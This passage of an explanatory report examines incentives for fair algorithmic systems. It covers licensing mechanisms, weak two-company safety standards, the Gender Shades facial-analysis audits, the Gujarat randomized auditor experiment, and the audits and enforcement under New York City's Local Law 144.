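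If the failing set is closed and convex, a straight line, or its equivalent in more dimensions, can separate any compliant tool from all the failing ones. The regulator can use this line to design a licence that pays more than its fee only for tools on the compliant side. The set must be closed because expected earnings change gradually with a tool's results. No licence could be profitable for a tool with a ratio of exactly 0.8 but unprofitable for every tool just below it, so the regulator would have to fail that tool too.

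A checklist can violate the condition even when every item satisfies it. The four-fifths rule has two requirements: women's selection rate must be at least four-fifths of men's, and men's must be at least four-fifths of women's. If every developer faces the same mix of applicants and borderline cases count as failures, each requirement has a convex failing set. But a tool fails the checklist if it fails either requirement, and the combined failing set is not convex because the compliant tools lie between its two parts. A checklist with separate requirements for accuracy, fairness and safety can have the same problem.

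Singh and colleagues suggest two ways around this. The first is to treat every mixture of failing tools as failing, which keeps out all non-compliant developers but may also exclude compliant ones. Under the four-fifths rule, if the regulator counts only how many men and women advance, the only tools to pass would be those whose selection rates for men and women add up to more than 180%, which is too high to be useful for screening. The second is to regulate a related measure that meets the condition, such as a weighted average of accuracy across groups instead of the accuracy for the worst-served group.

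One simulation, in which the difference between two groups' selection rates had to stay below 60 percentage points, tested a substitute measure. This was how often two people, one drawn at random from each group, would get different decisions. It kept out non-compliant developers, but compliant ones began to enter only when their gap in selection rates was about 45 points. In another experiment, a model that often identified birds by the background of the photograph couldn't earn back its fee of 15, while one that relied less on the background reached the limit of 250.

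The theorem is a useful warning about what licences can achieve, but it doesn't show that mixing tools is harmful. Applicants sent to A or B at random have equal chances, although two people with identical qualifications may get different results because of the draw. A regulator that objects to this needs to set a requirement for how individuals are treated, as well as one for group rates.

The mechanism also depends on developers knowing how their own tools perform and entering only if they expect a profit. The regulator must be able to control their earnings, and the tool it tests must be the one used on real applicants. Singh and colleagues treat each developer's tool as fixed. A developer would spend 100 on making an unfair tool fair only if the licence increased its expected profit by more than 100.

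### When a weak rule makes things worse

Many AI products involve two companies, such as a provider of a general language model and a firm that adapts it for hiring. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows that a minimum standard for the second company alone can make the final product less safe.

In their simplest model, the general provider first brings the technology to some level of safety, and the specialist then raises it. Customers pay more for a safer product, and the two companies share the revenue. Each company's cost is the square of its contribution, so large improvements are disproportionately expensive. The table gives results for one version, in which revenue equals the final safety level and is split evenly.

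| Minimum standard | Provider's contribution | Final safety | Provider's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Specialist must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.005 |
| Provider must reach 0.5, specialist 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Without regulation, each company contributes 0.25, for a total safety level of 0.5. If the law requires the specialist to reach 0.49, the provider can contribute nothing and leave the specialist to supply the full amount. The specialist still makes a tiny profit, so it stays in the market. Safety drops only slightly, to 0.49, but any standard between 0.375 and 0.5 also reduces it. A standard of 0.4 would lower safety to 0.4, while a standard above 0.5 would raise it.

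Laufer and colleagues prove that in every version of this simple model where both companies get a share of the revenue, some weak standard for the specialist backfires. The result depends on the provider acting first, knowing that the law will force the specialist to make up the difference.

It also requires customers to recognise safety and pay for it. If buyers couldn't tell safe products from unsafe ones, as in a market for lemons, neither company would have invested in safety, so a weak standard couldn't reduce that investment. The model is therefore more relevant to qualities that customers notice, such as whether a chatbot insults them, than to a hiring tool's treatment of rejected applicants.

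Suitable standards for both companies avoid the problem and can even raise both their profits, as the last row of the table shows. The companies can't reach this result through an informal promise, because once the provider has invested 0.5, the specialist earns more by adding only 0.25. Laufer and colleagues suggest this may be one reason some companies ask for regulation.

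## Field experiments and before-and-after studies of incentives

Researchers need a case where an incentive changed, and a measurement of what happened next, to test whether companies and auditors respond to incentives as the economic models predict. The best-known case for AI companies is a public audit of facial-analysis software. The best evidence on auditors comes from a randomised experiment on factories in India.

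### Naming companies in public

In spring 2017, Buolamwini and Gebru tested three commercial products that guess from a photograph whether a person is male or female (*Gender Shades*, 2018). The products came from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a brand of the Chinese company Megvii. Developers could send photographs to these services and use the results in their own applications.

Buolamwini and Gebru examined two test collections in which 80% and 86% of the people had lighter skin. A product could score well on these while failing on darker faces, so the researchers assembled official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, countries with many women in parliament and a wide range of skin colours. A dermatologist assigned each face to one of six skin types, which the researchers grouped into lighter and darker. The table shows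 the percentage of faces that each product misclassified.

| Product | All faces | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Face++ | 10.0 | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| IBM | 12.1 | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 |

Darker women were 21% of the faces but accounted for more than 60% of each product's errors. Poorer photographs from some African parliaments could have explained part of this gap, so Buolamwini and Gebru looked at the South African portraits alone, which were consistent in quality. Microsoft's product misclassified 24% of the darker women in that subset and nobody else. Buolamwini and Gebru caution that skin colour may not be the whole cause, because it may correlate with facial shapes or styles of dress that were rare in the training data.

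The researchers sent the paper to the three companies in December 2017 with the company names removed, and published it with the names in February 2018. That August, Buolamwini and Raji repeated the test on the same faces for *Actionable Auditing* (2019) and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos.

| Company | Named in the first audit | Error on darker women, 2017 | Error on darker women, 2018 | Error on all faces, 2018 |
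|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | 1.6% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | 4.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% | 6.6% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% | 8.7% |

All three named companies had released new versions, IBM after 66 days and the others after about 190. The new versions' overall error rates were 6 to 8 percentage points lower, so the companies had not reduced overall accuracy to treat the groups more equally.

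IBM tested its new version on a similar set of faces and announced an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women, about a fifth of the rate that outside researchers found. IBM had counted only the answers in which its software was at least 99% confident, while the researchers counted every answer.

### What a comparison of five companies cannot prove

The audit probably made a difference. IBM and Microsoft both referred to it when they announced their new versions, and the largest improvements were for the group it had singled out. Naming several competitors at once may also have added pressure, since none would want to be the last to fix the problem.

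But nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos on these faces in 2017. Amazon's error rate for darker women might have been 31% all along, or it might have fallen from 50%, in which case Amazon improved about as much as Microsoft without being named. The researchers also picked the first three companies partly for their market share, and added Amazon after learning that it was promoting its software to police, so the companies weren't a random sample. Kairos had responded publicly to the first audit, so the publicity had probably affected it too.

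Five companies would be too few to show that naming had an effect, even if the named ones had been chosen at random. The three named companies had the three lowest error rates for darker women in 2018, but if naming had no effect, random selection would produce this result one time in ten. IBM released its new version so soon that the company may have started work on it before seeing the results.

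The companies could also have tuned their products to the test. The researchers kept their collection of faces private, but anyone could have rebuilt it from the published description and the parliaments' websites. The error rates may therefore have fallen less on other faces.

### Beyond the tested task

Police usually want facial recognition to identify a person, which is a different task from guessing the person's sex. In 2019, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested 189 recognition algorithms. When they compared two photographs, false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones, depending on the algorithm. Differences in error rates between groups were therefore still widespread after the three named products had improved at guessing sex, though the test doesn't show how those products did at recognition.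 According to Raji and colleagues, NIST's regular tests had not measured demographic differences before the *Gender Shades* audit, so the audit may have influenced other testers as well as companies.

Accuracy can also differ between groups that the original audit did not compare. *My Kind of Woman* (2024) reports that Amazon's software correctly classified every woman the researchers labelled attractive, but only 89% of those they labelled unattractive. Amazon's software was still the most reliable of the three products tested.

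A narrow audit can encourage a company to neglect ethical concerns the audit doesn't cover. IBM responded to the criticism by building a more diverse set of faces from Flickr photographs, but the people pictured had not agreed to the use of their photographs in facial recognition. Raji and colleagues cite Clearview AI, which advertised perfect accuracy across demographic groups while facing legal action over how it had collected its photographs.

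The companies later withdrew some of these products or restricted their use. In June 2020, IBM said it would stop selling facial recognition, and Fortune (2020) reported that Amazon suspended police use of its software for a year within days. NDTV reported that Amazon had disputed the findings about its software, but the company extended the suspension indefinitely in May 2021, according to Computer Weekly. In June 2022, Microsoft stopped offering new customers software that infers gender, age or emotional state from a face, citing the risk of stereotyping and discrimination.

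These decisions went much further than lowering error rates, but they are harder to attribute to the audit. IBM and Amazon acted during the national protests after the police killing of George Floyd. Amazon had not been in the first audit, so comparing named and unnamed companies no longer helps isolate the audit's effect.

### The auditor experiment in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with a high potential to pollute to file a yearly environmental audit. Under the original rules, each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who measured air and water pollution on three visits a year and reported to the state regulator. Auditors had to be recertified every two years, could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for false reports.

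Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile factory would have cost about 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system. They studied 473 plants, most of them textile factories, and randomly assigned about half to new rules for 2009 and 2010:

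- The researchers chose each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-check a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the re-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

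An audit team could take on at most 15 plants a year. If each plant had a 20% chance of a re-check, a team that falsified all 15 reports had about a 96% chance that at least one would be re-checked.

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also sent the colleges to a sample of plants under the old rules. For dust from boiler chimneys, one of the pollutants measured, auditors had reported 7% of these plants above the legal limit, but the re-checks found 59% above it. The auditors' readings also clustered suspiciously just below the limit, with 73% between 75% and 100% of it, compared with 19% of the re-check readings.

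The next table covers all the pollutants and uses the researchers' regression estimates.

| Readings within the legal limit | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| According to the auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| According to the re-checks | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Difference | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |

The new rules therefore eliminated about four fifths of the false reports of compliance. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules, and these firms reported more violations at the plants where the new rules applied, so the improvement wasn't only because the rules attracted more honest auditors.

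### Whether the factories polluted less

About six months after the last audits, Duflo and colleagues measured pollution at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, while the difference in air pollution was small enough to be due to chance. The share of readings within the legal limits was only 2.7 percentage points higher, which could also be due to chance.

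The cuts were concentrated among the dirtiest plants, probably because of how the regulator punished violations. The regulator threatened closure or cut off a plant's power in fewer than 10% of cases where the plant exceeded a limit by less than half, but in more than 70% of cases where it exceeded a limit more than tenfold. An honest audit report gave a plant a strong reason to clean up only if a serious penalty was likely to follow.

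The size of the pollution reduction is less certain than the improvement in reporting. Part of it comes from a few extremely dirty plants under the old rules. When the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings, the estimate fell from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations. They argue that the extreme readings are genuine because these plants also had poor records at other times. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from the researchers' own network, J-PAL, describes a 28% cut in air and water pollution. That wording suggests a clearer effect on air pollution than the experiment found.

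The experiment also tested the reforms as a package, so it can't show how much each part contributed. Without re-checks, auditors could have collected the higher fee and kept inventing readings. If plants had still chosen their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still have helped auditors win business. There is some separate evidence that the accuracy bonus had an effect. Pollution readings in the auditors' reports jumped at the start of the second year, when the bonus began, but only at plants under the new rules. However, the researchers did not randomly assign the bonus within that group.

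Duflo and colleagues estimate that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300, though they call these figures tentative. They also warn that the results could weaken over time, for example if the re-checkers began to collude with the auditors. In 2015, Gujarat introduced software that assigns auditors at random across the state. 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* confirms that the regulator adopted random assignment and predetermined fees. The experiment can't show whether these two measures would work equally well without the re-checks and the bonus.

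### Would central payment work for AI audits?

Duflo and colleagues caution that their findings from factories may not apply to other industries. But the conflict of interest is similar when an employer or a software firm hires its own auditor, as employers do in New York City. Raji and colleagues collect evidence of the same problem elsewhere. Inspectors of suppliers' factories are more lenient towards places they have inspected before, and financial auditors do worse work for clients who may buy other services from them.

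Voluntary audits of hiring software have similar weaknesses. Pymetrics helped choose the questions its auditors would ask. HireVue required people to sign a confidentiality agreement before they could read its audit report. HireVue's auditor reviewed documents about only one of the company's assessments and did not independently test its data or models.

Raji and colleagues therefore see significant benefits in having a regulator or an accreditation body choose AI auditors, or in paying them from a central fund. They also suggest an oversight board, modelled on the one the United States created for financial auditors after the Enron accounting scandal. The board could discipline auditors, forbid them to sell other services to the companies they audit, and decide whether companies must change auditors regularly.

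A version of the Gujarat system for hiring tools might require every employer that uses one to pay a fixed fee to the regulator, which would choose the auditor by lot. A second auditor would repeat a random fifth of the tests, and the first auditor's pay would depend on how closely the results matched. Repeating a test could be easier than in a factory, where pollution varies from day to day. If the employer kept the original applications and the same version of the model, the second auditor could run the same cases. If the provider had changed the model between the two tests, the results might differ even if the first auditor was honest.

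Other differences make the transfer harder:

- Pollution auditors measure a quantity against a legal limit, but fairness has no single measure. Raji and colleagues recommend asking whether a system violates a particular law instead of asking in general whether it is biased. If the standard is vague, two honest auditors may disagree, and a bonus for matching results would be unfair.
- Auditors in Gujarat could enter the plant and take samples. Raji and colleagues found that the audit systems they surveyed in other industries all gave auditors some access to confidential information, while AI companies often decide what an outsider may see. An auditor with a guaranteed fee still can't test a model without access to it.
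- Regulators can find a factory more easily than they can find an algorithm, because companies rarely disclose that they are using one. Even in Gujarat, about 30% of the plants in the experiment filed no audit in a given year, and the new rules did not clearly change that.
- An auditor may need a long time to understand a complicated AI system. Duflo and colleagues suggest that where learning about a client is expensive, regulators might assign auditors for several years. The danger is that auditors become too friendly with the companies they know well, and the evidence on forced rotation is mixed.

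The penalties may be the most important difference. In the year before the experiment, Gujarat's regulator cut off the electricity or water of about one in ten of the plants that filed audits. If an AI regulator rarely punished anyone, central payment might produce honest reports of unfair tools while the tools stayed the same.

### Customers and investors

Employers could pay more for fair tools, and investors could sell their shares in companies whose tools are unfair. Neither the facial-analysis studies nor the Gujarat experiment measured how such pressure affects a company.

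What customers buy is better evidence of demand for honest audits than what they say they would pay. Employers asked how much extra they would pay for a certified hiring tool may overstate the amount, since answering commits them to nothing. Raji and colleagues cite vehicle-testing studies in which car owners chose lenient inspectors and were less likely to return to emissions testers that had failed their cars. An employer that needs an audit only to satisfy the law may also prefer an easy pass. Honest auditors are sometimes in demand, though. Even in Gujarat's old system, Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more.

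Publishing results can work even if customers don't respond. J-PAL describes a trial in the neighbouring state of Maharashtra that publicly rated factories from one to five stars for their pollution. Pilot results suggest that the regulator was more likely to send rated plants a formal notice that could lead to legal action. This is evidence that disclosure affected the regulator's behaviour, but it doesn't show that customers stopped buying from the dirtiest plants.

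Some of Amazon's shareholders urged it to stop selling facial recognition to the police, in a letter that cited *Gender Shades*. Amazon later suspended police use, but it did so days after IBM's decision and during the protests, so the timing doesn't show that the shareholders persuaded it.

Share prices could provide more systematic evidence. In an event study, researchers compare the change in a company's share price after some news with the change they would expect from the rest of the market. If its shares fall by 3% on a day when similar shares fall by 2%, the news might explain the extra percentage point. This method is poorly suited to a single product at a large company. If facial analysis made up a thousandth of a company's value, losing the whole business would lower the share price by about 0.1%, too little to distinguish from ordinary daily movements. A larger fall would show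 that investors expected the scandal to be expensive, but researchers would still have to check whether the company made its product fairer.

Changing auditors' incentives has the strongest causal evidence of the three pressures, because Duflo and colleagues assigned the new rules at random and independently checked the reports and the pollution. Public naming probably helped improve three facial-analysis products, but that comparison was not randomized and had no earlier results for the unnamed companies. Pressure from customers and investors has the weakest evidence, mostly individual cases and comparisons with other markets.

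## What New York City's mandatory bias audits show

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to get an independent bias audit every year and publish the results. The City Council passed the law in late 2021, and the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing it on 5 July 2023. It was the first law to require bias audits of commercial algorithms, and several research teams have since studied how it works in practice.

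### What employers have to do

The duties fall on the employer, not on the software firm that sells the tool. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a list of questions and answers, explains what an employer hiring for a New York office must do before using a covered tool:

- Get a bias audit from an independent auditor within the past year.
- Publish a summary of the results, and the date it began using the tool.
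- Tell applicants who live in the city, at least ten business days ahead, that it will use the tool and what the tool assesses.

The audit has to report selection rates and impact ratios for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. With two sexes and the seven racial and ethnic groups in federal employment reports, one tool can have up to 23 impact ratios. The audit doesn't have to cover age or disability.

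The notice must explain how to ask for a different selection process if one is available. But the city's rules (AGORA, *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools*, 2023) don't require employers to offer one. An applicant who distrusts the tool may have no choice but to apply elsewhere.

The law also sets no minimum impact ratio. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, because the law, according to DCWP, "does not require any specific actions based on the results". Ordinary discrimination law still applies, but the Commission on Human Rights, rather than DCWP, enforces the city's version.

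The fines are for missing audits and notices. According to the text in AGORA's *NYC Local Law 144*, they are at most $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use is a separate violation. An employer that used one unaudited tool every day for a year could owe up to $546,500 ($500 + 364 × $1,500).

### Who decides whether the law applies

A tool is covered only if it "substantially assists or replaces" human judgement. Under the city's rules, this means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including those a person reached.

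Suppose two employers buy the same scoring tool. One gives the score a weight of 50%, the recruiter's opinion 30% and experience 20%. This employer needs an audit because the score counts for more than any other criterion. The other employer gives the score and the recruiter's opinion 40% each, so it needs an audit only if it lets the score overrule the recruiter. The tool could affect applicants the same way in both cases.

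Each employer decides for itself whether the law covers its tool and doesn't have to tell anyone what it decided. Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, attribute the law's narrow definition of covered tools to industry lobbying and report that most companies considered their tools exempt.

For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students act as job seekers and search the websites of 391 employers about five months after enforcement of the law began. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices from 13 (3%).

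Of the 391 employers, 18 posted audits, but some of the others may not have used a tool the law covers. The compliance rate for audits was 5% if all 391 used one, 18% if only 100 did, and 100% if only the 18 that posted audits did. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders can't tell whether a missing audit breaks the law because they can't tell whether the law applies.

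An employer without a visible audit might not use an automated hiring tool, might never have heard of the law, or might have decided that its tool was exempt. It might still be looking for an auditor, or have posted the report where the students didn't find it. It might also have done the audit but kept the results private to avoid legal trouble.

The reports in this study contained 386 impact ratios, of which 96% were above 0.8. These published ratios probably make hiring tools in general look fairer than they are, because employers with worse results had more reason to withhold them or to decide that the law didn't apply.

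### What the published audits contain

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) made the largest collection of these audits in *Auditing the Audits*. Between July 2023 and November 2024, they found 44 reports covering 116 audits, each of one tool for one type of job. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, or roughly ten, had an audit. An industry report found that more than 98% of Fortune 500 companies use applicant tracking software, which often includes automated screening. Some of that software would be exempt, and some of the companies may not hire in New York, so the difference doesn't measure how many broke the law.

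The researchers spent hundreds of hours finding the reports because the city keeps no public collection. Some employers replaced the old report with a new one at the same web address. One report disappeared before the researchers had finished checking their data, so they had to drop it. They found a 2024 follow-up for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. The other employers may have missed their yearly audit or stopped using the tool.

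In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier study, in which 96% of ratios were above 0.8, because each audit has many ratios. If 4% of ratios are low and they fall at random, an audit with 20 ratios has a 56% chance of including at least one low ratio. All the low ratios were for race or for combinations of race and sex. Some may be due to chance, since many of these groups are small and the city doesn't require a test of statistical significance.

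The auditors didn't all calculate impact ratios the same way. The rules require dividing each group's rate by the highest group's rate, so no ratio should exceed 1, but 54% of the audits had at least one that did. The choice of comparison group can change an audit's conclusion. If three groups have selection rates of 60%, 50% and 42%, the lowest group's ratio is 0.70 against the first group and 0.84 against the second.

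Readers also lacked basic facts about the tools. Gerchick and colleagues couldn't find the type of job in 62% of the audits or the date of first use, which the law requires, in 86%. Without version numbers, they couldn't tell whether a different result in 2024 came from a change to the tool.

### Applicants whose sex or race is unknown

Many applicants don't state their sex or race. In 83% of the audits, this information was missing for some of the people the tool had assessed, and in several it was missing for well over half of them. The auditor has to report how many people this affects but leaves them out of the impact ratios. DCWP forbids auditors to infer sex or race from other information.

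Suppose 40 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men advance, and the tool also assesses 20 people whose sex wasn't recorded. The published ratio is 0.8, which just passes the four-fifths rule. The true ratio depends on the sex of those 20 people and which of them advanced.

| The 20 unrecorded applicants | Women's selection rate | Men's selection rate | Women's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out, as in the published audit | 40/100 = 40% | 50/100 = 50% | 0.80 |
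| All women, all rejected | 40/120 = 33% | 50/100 = 50% | 0.67 |
| All men, all rejected | 40/100 = 40% | 50/120 = 42% | 0.96 |
| All women, all advanced | 60/120 = 50% | 50/100 = 50% | 1.00 |

Gerchick and colleagues did a similar calculation for every audit that gave the number of unrecorded applicants. Suppose a group has *a* known applicants, of whom *s* advanced, and *x* people are unrecorded. If all *x* belong to this group, its selection rate is between *s*/(*a* + *x*), if they were all rejected, and (*s* + *x*)/(*a* + *x*), if they all advanced. Dividing these limits by the highest published group rate gives a range for the group's impact ratio.

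The bottom of the range was below 0.8 for 70% of the impact ratios. This is close to a worst case because, as the researchers acknowledge, the missing people are unlikely to all belong to one group. They also divided the missing people among the groups in the same proportions as the known applicants. In the example, ten of the 20 would then be women, and the lowest possible ratio would be (40/110)/0.5 = 0.73. Under this assumption, the share of ratios that could be below 0.8 dropped to 28%.

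The 28% and 70% figures show how many published passes the missing data could have reversed, not how many results were really below the threshold. The uncertainty is greatest for the smallest groups. For Native Hawaiian and American Indian applicants, even a little missing data could change the ratio to almost any value.

The rules let auditors leave a group out of the impact ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data. With 10,000 applicants, that could be as many as 199 people. The summary must still give the group's size and selection rate, so readers can calculate the ratio themselves.

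### Audits that use other employers' data, or invented data

A tool's effects depend on the employer's cut-off and applicants, but an audit may include few of that employer's own decisions. The rules let auditors combine records from several employers that use the same tool, even if they hire for different kinds of job. An employer can rely on the combined result if it contributed some data or has never used the tool before.

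Suppose an employer advances 20 of 100 women and 40 of 100 men, an impact ratio of 0.5. Its vendor combines these records with those of other employers, which together advanced 45% of 9,900 women and 50% of 9,900 men. Over all 20,000 applicants, the ratio is 0.90. The employer can publish that figure, and readers could not tell from it that the employer's own ratio was 0.5.

Gerchick and colleagues usually couldn't tell how much of an employer's own data its audit contained. They also found many identical numbers in audits posted by different companies, including JetBlue, Pfizer, Citizens and Burlington. DCI Consulting Group conducted all the audits with these duplicates, and nearly all were of HireVue tools. Combining data, which the law allows, could explain the duplicates, but the reports didn't include enough detail to confirm it.

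For tools that give scores, the audit uses the median score as the cut-off, but few employers do. As the earlier example with two bell curves showed, a difference between groups that looks small when half the applicants advance can fail the four-fifths rule when only the top 1% advance.

If an employer has too few records for a statistically significant audit, the auditor may use test data instead, and DCWP has set no requirements for the quality of that data. About 16% of the reports used test data, 75% used real records, and the rest didn't make the source of their data clear. One audit used a random number generator to produce the applicants' scores. Random scores that ignore sex and race will give impact ratios close to 1 in a large enough sample, however unfair the real tool is. In another audit, the test data produced the same selection rate for every group.

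Some companies nevertheless drew strong conclusions. One audit based entirely on test data marked every result green, for "clear". One auditor passed tools even when the sex or race of most applicants was unknown. The researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool, though employers might not have published failing reports.

### Auditors' access and independence

Groves and colleagues studied the law from the auditors' perspective, interviewing 17 experts and practitioners between July 2023 and January 2024. One of them didn't agree to be quoted. The researchers had sent 42 invitations, and some auditors with published reports declined, so the interviews may not represent the whole market.

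Auditors had great difficulty getting data from employers and vendors. The law contributes to this problem by making employers responsible for the audit, even though vendors usually run the systems and may hold the records. According to Wright and colleagues, employers and their auditors also usually lack direct access to the model's workings or training data. The city had few alternatives because it can regulate employers within its borders but not software firms based elsewhere.

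The interviewees also disagreed about who counts as a legitimate auditor. The rules bar auditors with a stake in the tool or the companies involved, but DCWP doesn't approve auditors, and a vendor can hire the auditor for its own product and coordinate the data collection. Nobody has independently re-tested New York's audits to check their accuracy, as Duflo and colleagues did with factory audits in Gujarat.

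The law sets no passing score, but auditors in nine of the interviews said they had to address the four-fifths rule to satisfy their clients, even though they considered it a flawed target. Employers care about the rule because a published ratio below 0.8 could attract a lawsuit or a federal investigation.

### Three years of light enforcement

At first, the city mostly waited for complaints. DCWP asks people who complain to describe the job, the name and type of the tool, any notice they received and the suspected violation. An applicant who received no notice will rarely know that the employer used a tool, let alone its name.

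In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it ineffective. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75% of the state's test calls to the city's helpline about automated hiring tools never reached the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP). *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026* (2026), a vendor's blog post and a weaker source, gives the figure as nine of 12 calls and reports only two complaints in two years. The helpline told one test caller to complain to the employer supposedly breaking the law.

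DCWP had also checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the state found at least 17 possible violations in the same audits. DCWP's staff had not used the agency's own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

Timko and Schmidt give more detail in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, though they write for DCI Consulting Group, which sells these audits and benefits if employers expect stricter enforcement. They report that the possible violations concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and how employers had posted the results. They also explain that the 32 companies came from researchers' lists of employers that had published audits. The city's check therefore couldn't find any employer that had skipped the audit.

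DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely mainly on complaints. But widespread non-compliance would leave little evidence, because an employer that publishes nothing looks the same whether or not it is breaking the law. Only an agency that asks employers what tools they use could tell the difference. Wright and colleagues thought the law gave DCWP no power to investigate without a complaint, while the Comptroller concluded that it could but rarely did.

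The agency fully accepted 10 of the state's 13 recommendations and part of another. It agreed to handle complaints better, check that employers renew their audits, and use interviews and demonstrations of tools in its investigations. It declined to study why there were so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to fully investigate the possible violations the state had found.

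Samuel Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, has since taken over DCWP. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's November warning to its clients, describes a much more aggressive agency under him. DCWP has more money and staff, and a new research and analytics division. WilmerHale advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. In October, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reported that Levine's strategy for AI emphasises enforcing existing laws.

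This may lead to penalties under Local Law 144, but there is no public sign of a fine or settlement so far. DCWP does enforce other employment laws. In July, the City of New York (2026) announced that cases over work schedules and time off, including one against Walgreens, would bring workers more than $2 million. Those violations are easier to find because workers know when an employer changes their shift without notice, while a rejected applicant can't tell whether the law required an audit.

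### Whether the penalties give employers a reason to comply

Suppose an audit costs $20,000 and an employer would lose no business by skipping it. The maximum fine for a year of unaudited use is $546,500, so the expected penalty exceeds the cost of the audit if the chance of paying the full fine is above 3.7%. At the lowest daily fines for repeated violations, the total for a year is about $182,000, and the threshold is 11%.

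The actual chance has probably been far lower. If 1,000 employers were breaking the law and the city fined one the maximum each year, the expected penalty would be about $550. With 100 violators it would be about $5,500, still much less than the cost of an audit. Nobody knows the number of violators, and the city doesn't seem to have fined even one a year.

Larger fines would do little at that rate of enforcement. A tenfold increase would raise the expected penalty for each of the 1,000 violators only to about $5,500. If the city instead inspected 5% of covered employers a year, recognised every violation and imposed the current maximum fine, the expected penalty would be about $27,000, enough to make the audit worthwhile for employers.

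Complying may also cost an employer much more than the auditor's fee. Wright and colleagues point out that a published audit could provide evidence for a discrimination case, which can cost far more than the city's fines. An employer that suspects its tool is unfair therefore has the strongest reason not to test it. Publishing carries little risk for an employer with a fair tool, and may bring some good publicity.

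Even perfect enforcement would only give employers a reason to do the audit, because the fine is the same whether the impact ratio is 0.5 or 1. The law relies on applicants, journalists and discrimination lawyers to hold employers to account for unfair results. Applicants can't do much if they never see the audit, or if it mostly describes other employers' decisions.

### The case for the law, and proposals to improve it

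The main argument for the law is that publicity and a market for audits could improve hiring tools before regulators know enough to set detailed standards. DCWP says it left the rules on test data open to allow flexibility while good practice develops. The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (September 2026) cited the law as the first of its kind in the nation and an example of cities acting without comprehensive national legislation.

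Some critics of the law also see benefits in it. Wright and colleagues call it a promising and landmark law that created work for auditors and made more information public. The 116 audits that Gerchick and colleagues criticise exist because of it. But Wright and colleagues also conclude that nobody can tell whether the law has reduced discrimination. Measuring that would require comparable results from before the law, or from similar employers outside the city, and the published audits provide neither.

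Groves and colleagues want clearer definitions and measures, and more accountability. Gerchick and colleagues cite Lam and colleagues, who write from the auditors' side and point out that financial auditors must reach a stated conclusion. A similar duty in New York would need published guidelines, or auditors could continue to define "pass" for themselves.

Several of Gerchick and colleagues' ten recommendations would be fairly cheap to implement. Employers would send each audit to the city in a standard format, with the tool's version number and the dates of the data, and the city would keep all the audits on one public page. Auditors would have to explain whose data they had used and report results at a range of cut-offs, not just the median. Other recommendations, such as giving auditors deeper access and covering more protected groups, would cost more and require agreement on unsettled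 questions.

They also want auditors to calculate how far missing data could change each result, and to report the selection rate among applicants of unknown sex or race. That rate alone may not help much. If eight of the 20 unrecorded applicants in the example advanced, women's impact ratio could still be anywhere from 0.67 (if those eight were men and the other 12 were women) to almost 1 (if the eight were women and the 12 were men). Getting more applicants to state their sex and race would help more, perhaps through a trusted third party like the one in the InfoJobs trial.

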